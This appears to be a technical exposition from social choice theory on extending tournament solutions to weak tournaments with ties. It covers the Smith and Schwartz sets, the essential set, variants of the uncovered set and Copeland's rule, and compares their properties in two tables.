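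The conservative extension of the top cycle is the Smith set. With ties, an alternative x belongs to the Smith set exactly when it can reach every other alternative through a series of victories and ties. Take a shortest route from x to each alternative and break the ties along these routes in the direction of travel. This never requires breaking a tie both ways, because each step leads to an alternative one step further from x. In the resulting tournament, x reaches every alternative through victories alone, so it is in the top cycle. Conversely, if x is in the top cycle after the ties are broken, each victory along its routes was a victory or a tie in the weak tournament, so x is in the Smith set.

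### What it costs to elect only weak winners

Brandt and colleagues show that [S] inherits many properties from S, including monotonicity, stability and the strong superset property, which means that removing unchosen alternatives doesn't change the choice. They conclude that it's reasonable to study solutions on tournaments alone.

The exclusive principle, by contrast, is incompatible with the strong superset property. In the triple, a rule that satisfies the exclusive principle picks only a. If we remove c, which the rule did not choose, the remaining alternatives a and b tie. The strong superset property requires the rule to still pick only a, but swapping a and b changes nothing, so a rule that treats alternatives alike must pick both. The Schwartz set fails the property in this way, changing from {a} to {a, b} when c is removed.

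If a rule has the strong superset property, treats alternatives alike and follows majority rule on pairs, it can choose only {a, b} or {a, b, c} from the triple. With any other non-empty choice, removing unchosen alternatives can leave a pair from which the rule would choose wrongly. For instance, if it chose {a, c}, it would still have to choose both after b was removed, although a beats c.

A group that wants a final decision has good reason to elect a alone, since no majority would overturn it. If the group cares more that a losing alternative cannot change the result by withdrawing, the rule must also choose b, although c beats b.

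### The essential set

Without ties, the game that defines the bipartisan set has exactly one equilibrium lottery. With ties, a comparison between tied alternatives has a payoff of zero, and the game can have many equilibrium lotteries. If x and y are the only alternatives and they tie, every lottery over them is an equilibrium.

The earlier proof of uniqueness relied on the determinant being odd. When an alternative ties with y, its coefficient in the equation for y is 1 instead of 0 or 2, so the determinant can be even, including zero.

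Dutta and Laslier therefore define the essential set as all alternatives that have positive probability in at least one equilibrium lottery. Some equilibrium lottery gives all of them positive probability, because an average of equilibrium lotteries is also an equilibrium lottery.

The essential set contains every weak Condorcet winner. A player who always names a weak winner x never loses, so giving x probability 1 is an equilibrium. If x is a strict winner, that equilibrium is unique, as it is without ties, so the essential set is {x}.

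When there is a weak winner x, every other member of the essential set ties with x, because a lottery that uses an alternative x beats would lose to x on average. In the triple, a beats c, so an equilibrium lottery can't use c. Since c beats b, the lottery must also give b no more probability than a, or it would lose to c on average. An even draw between a and b meets both conditions, so the essential set is {a, b}.

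In the five-alternative example with a tie between a and d, the essential set is {a, d}. Choosing a or d with equal probability breaks even on average against a, b, c and d, and wins on average against e. The conservative extension of the bipartisan set is larger, {a, b, d}. But Brandt and colleagues note that in other weak tournaments the conservative extension is strictly smaller than the essential set.

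Dutta and Laslier prove that an alternative belongs to the essential set exactly when every equilibrium lottery breaks even against it. If the essential set is {x}, the only equilibrium lottery gives x probability 1. If x tied with some y, that lottery would break even against y, and y would also belong to the set, so x must be a strict winner. They also prove that the essential set is monotonic and has the strong superset property.

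The essential set is also easier to compute than the conservative extension of the bipartisan set. For each alternative x, a linear program can find the highest probability that any equilibrium lottery gives to x, and x belongs to the essential set if this probability is positive. The conservative extension is NP-hard to compute, as an earlier result by Brill, Freeman and Conitzer on unfinished tournaments implies, because we can treat a tie as a match that has not yet been played.

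### Several kinds of covering

Without ties, x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. Equivalently, x beats y, and everything that beats x also beats y. With ties, these conditions come apart. Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, compares the resulting relations, four of which require x to beat y:

| Relation | Second condition for x to cover y | Uncovered alternatives in the triple |
|---|---|---|
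| Gillies | everything that beats x also beats y | a, b |
| Bordes | everything that beats or ties with x also beats or ties with y | a, c |
| McKelvey | both conditions above | a, b, c |
| Deep | everything that beats or ties with x also beats y | a, b, c |

A weak winner is uncovered under all four relations, because nothing beats it. A strict winner covers every other alternative under all four, so it is the only uncovered alternative. But none of the four uncovered sets satisfies the exclusive principle, as the triple shows.

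Bordes's version also has a problem on this triple. Peris and Subiza require that if a rule chooses exactly two alternatives, those two tie. Gillies's version picks a and b, which tie, but Bordes's picks a and c, although a beats c.

Duggan also defines shallow covering, in which x covers y as long as x beats or ties with y and everything that beats x also beats or ties with y. If there are only two alternatives and they tie, each covers the other and nothing remains uncovered. Shallow covering therefore doesn't always give a usable rule.

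Deep covering gives the largest of these uncovered sets, and that set is the conservative extension of the uncovered set. The essential set, the minimal covering set under McKelvey's relation, McKelvey's uncovered set, the deep uncovered set and the Smith set are nested, each contained in the next. Any rule whose choices always include the essential set and stay within the Smith set elects a strict winner alone, includes every weak winner, and picks a single alternative only if that alternative is a strict winner.

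Some natural extensions leave out weak winners. Copeland's rule usually gives half a point for a tie. If we add to the original five-alternative example an alternative f that ties with all the others, f is the only weak winner. But f has 2.5 points, while a has 3.5 and wins alone, although d beats it. The conservative extension of Copeland's rule does include f, because f beats every other alternative if we break all its ties in its favour. *Condorcet choice functions and maximal elements* (Subiza and Peris, 2005) introduced rules that select the weak winners whenever there are any.

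| Extension | Elects a strict winner alone | Includes every weak winner | Elects only weak winners if there are any | A single choice must be a strict winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith set | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Schwartz set | yes | yes | no | no |
| Conservative extension of a Condorcet-consistent solution | yes | yes | no | if the solution satisfies the converse condition |
| Essential set | yes | yes | no | yes |
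| Minimal covering set (McKelvey) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Uncovered sets (Gillies, Bordes, McKelvey, deep) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Copeland, half a point for a tie | yes | no | no | no |
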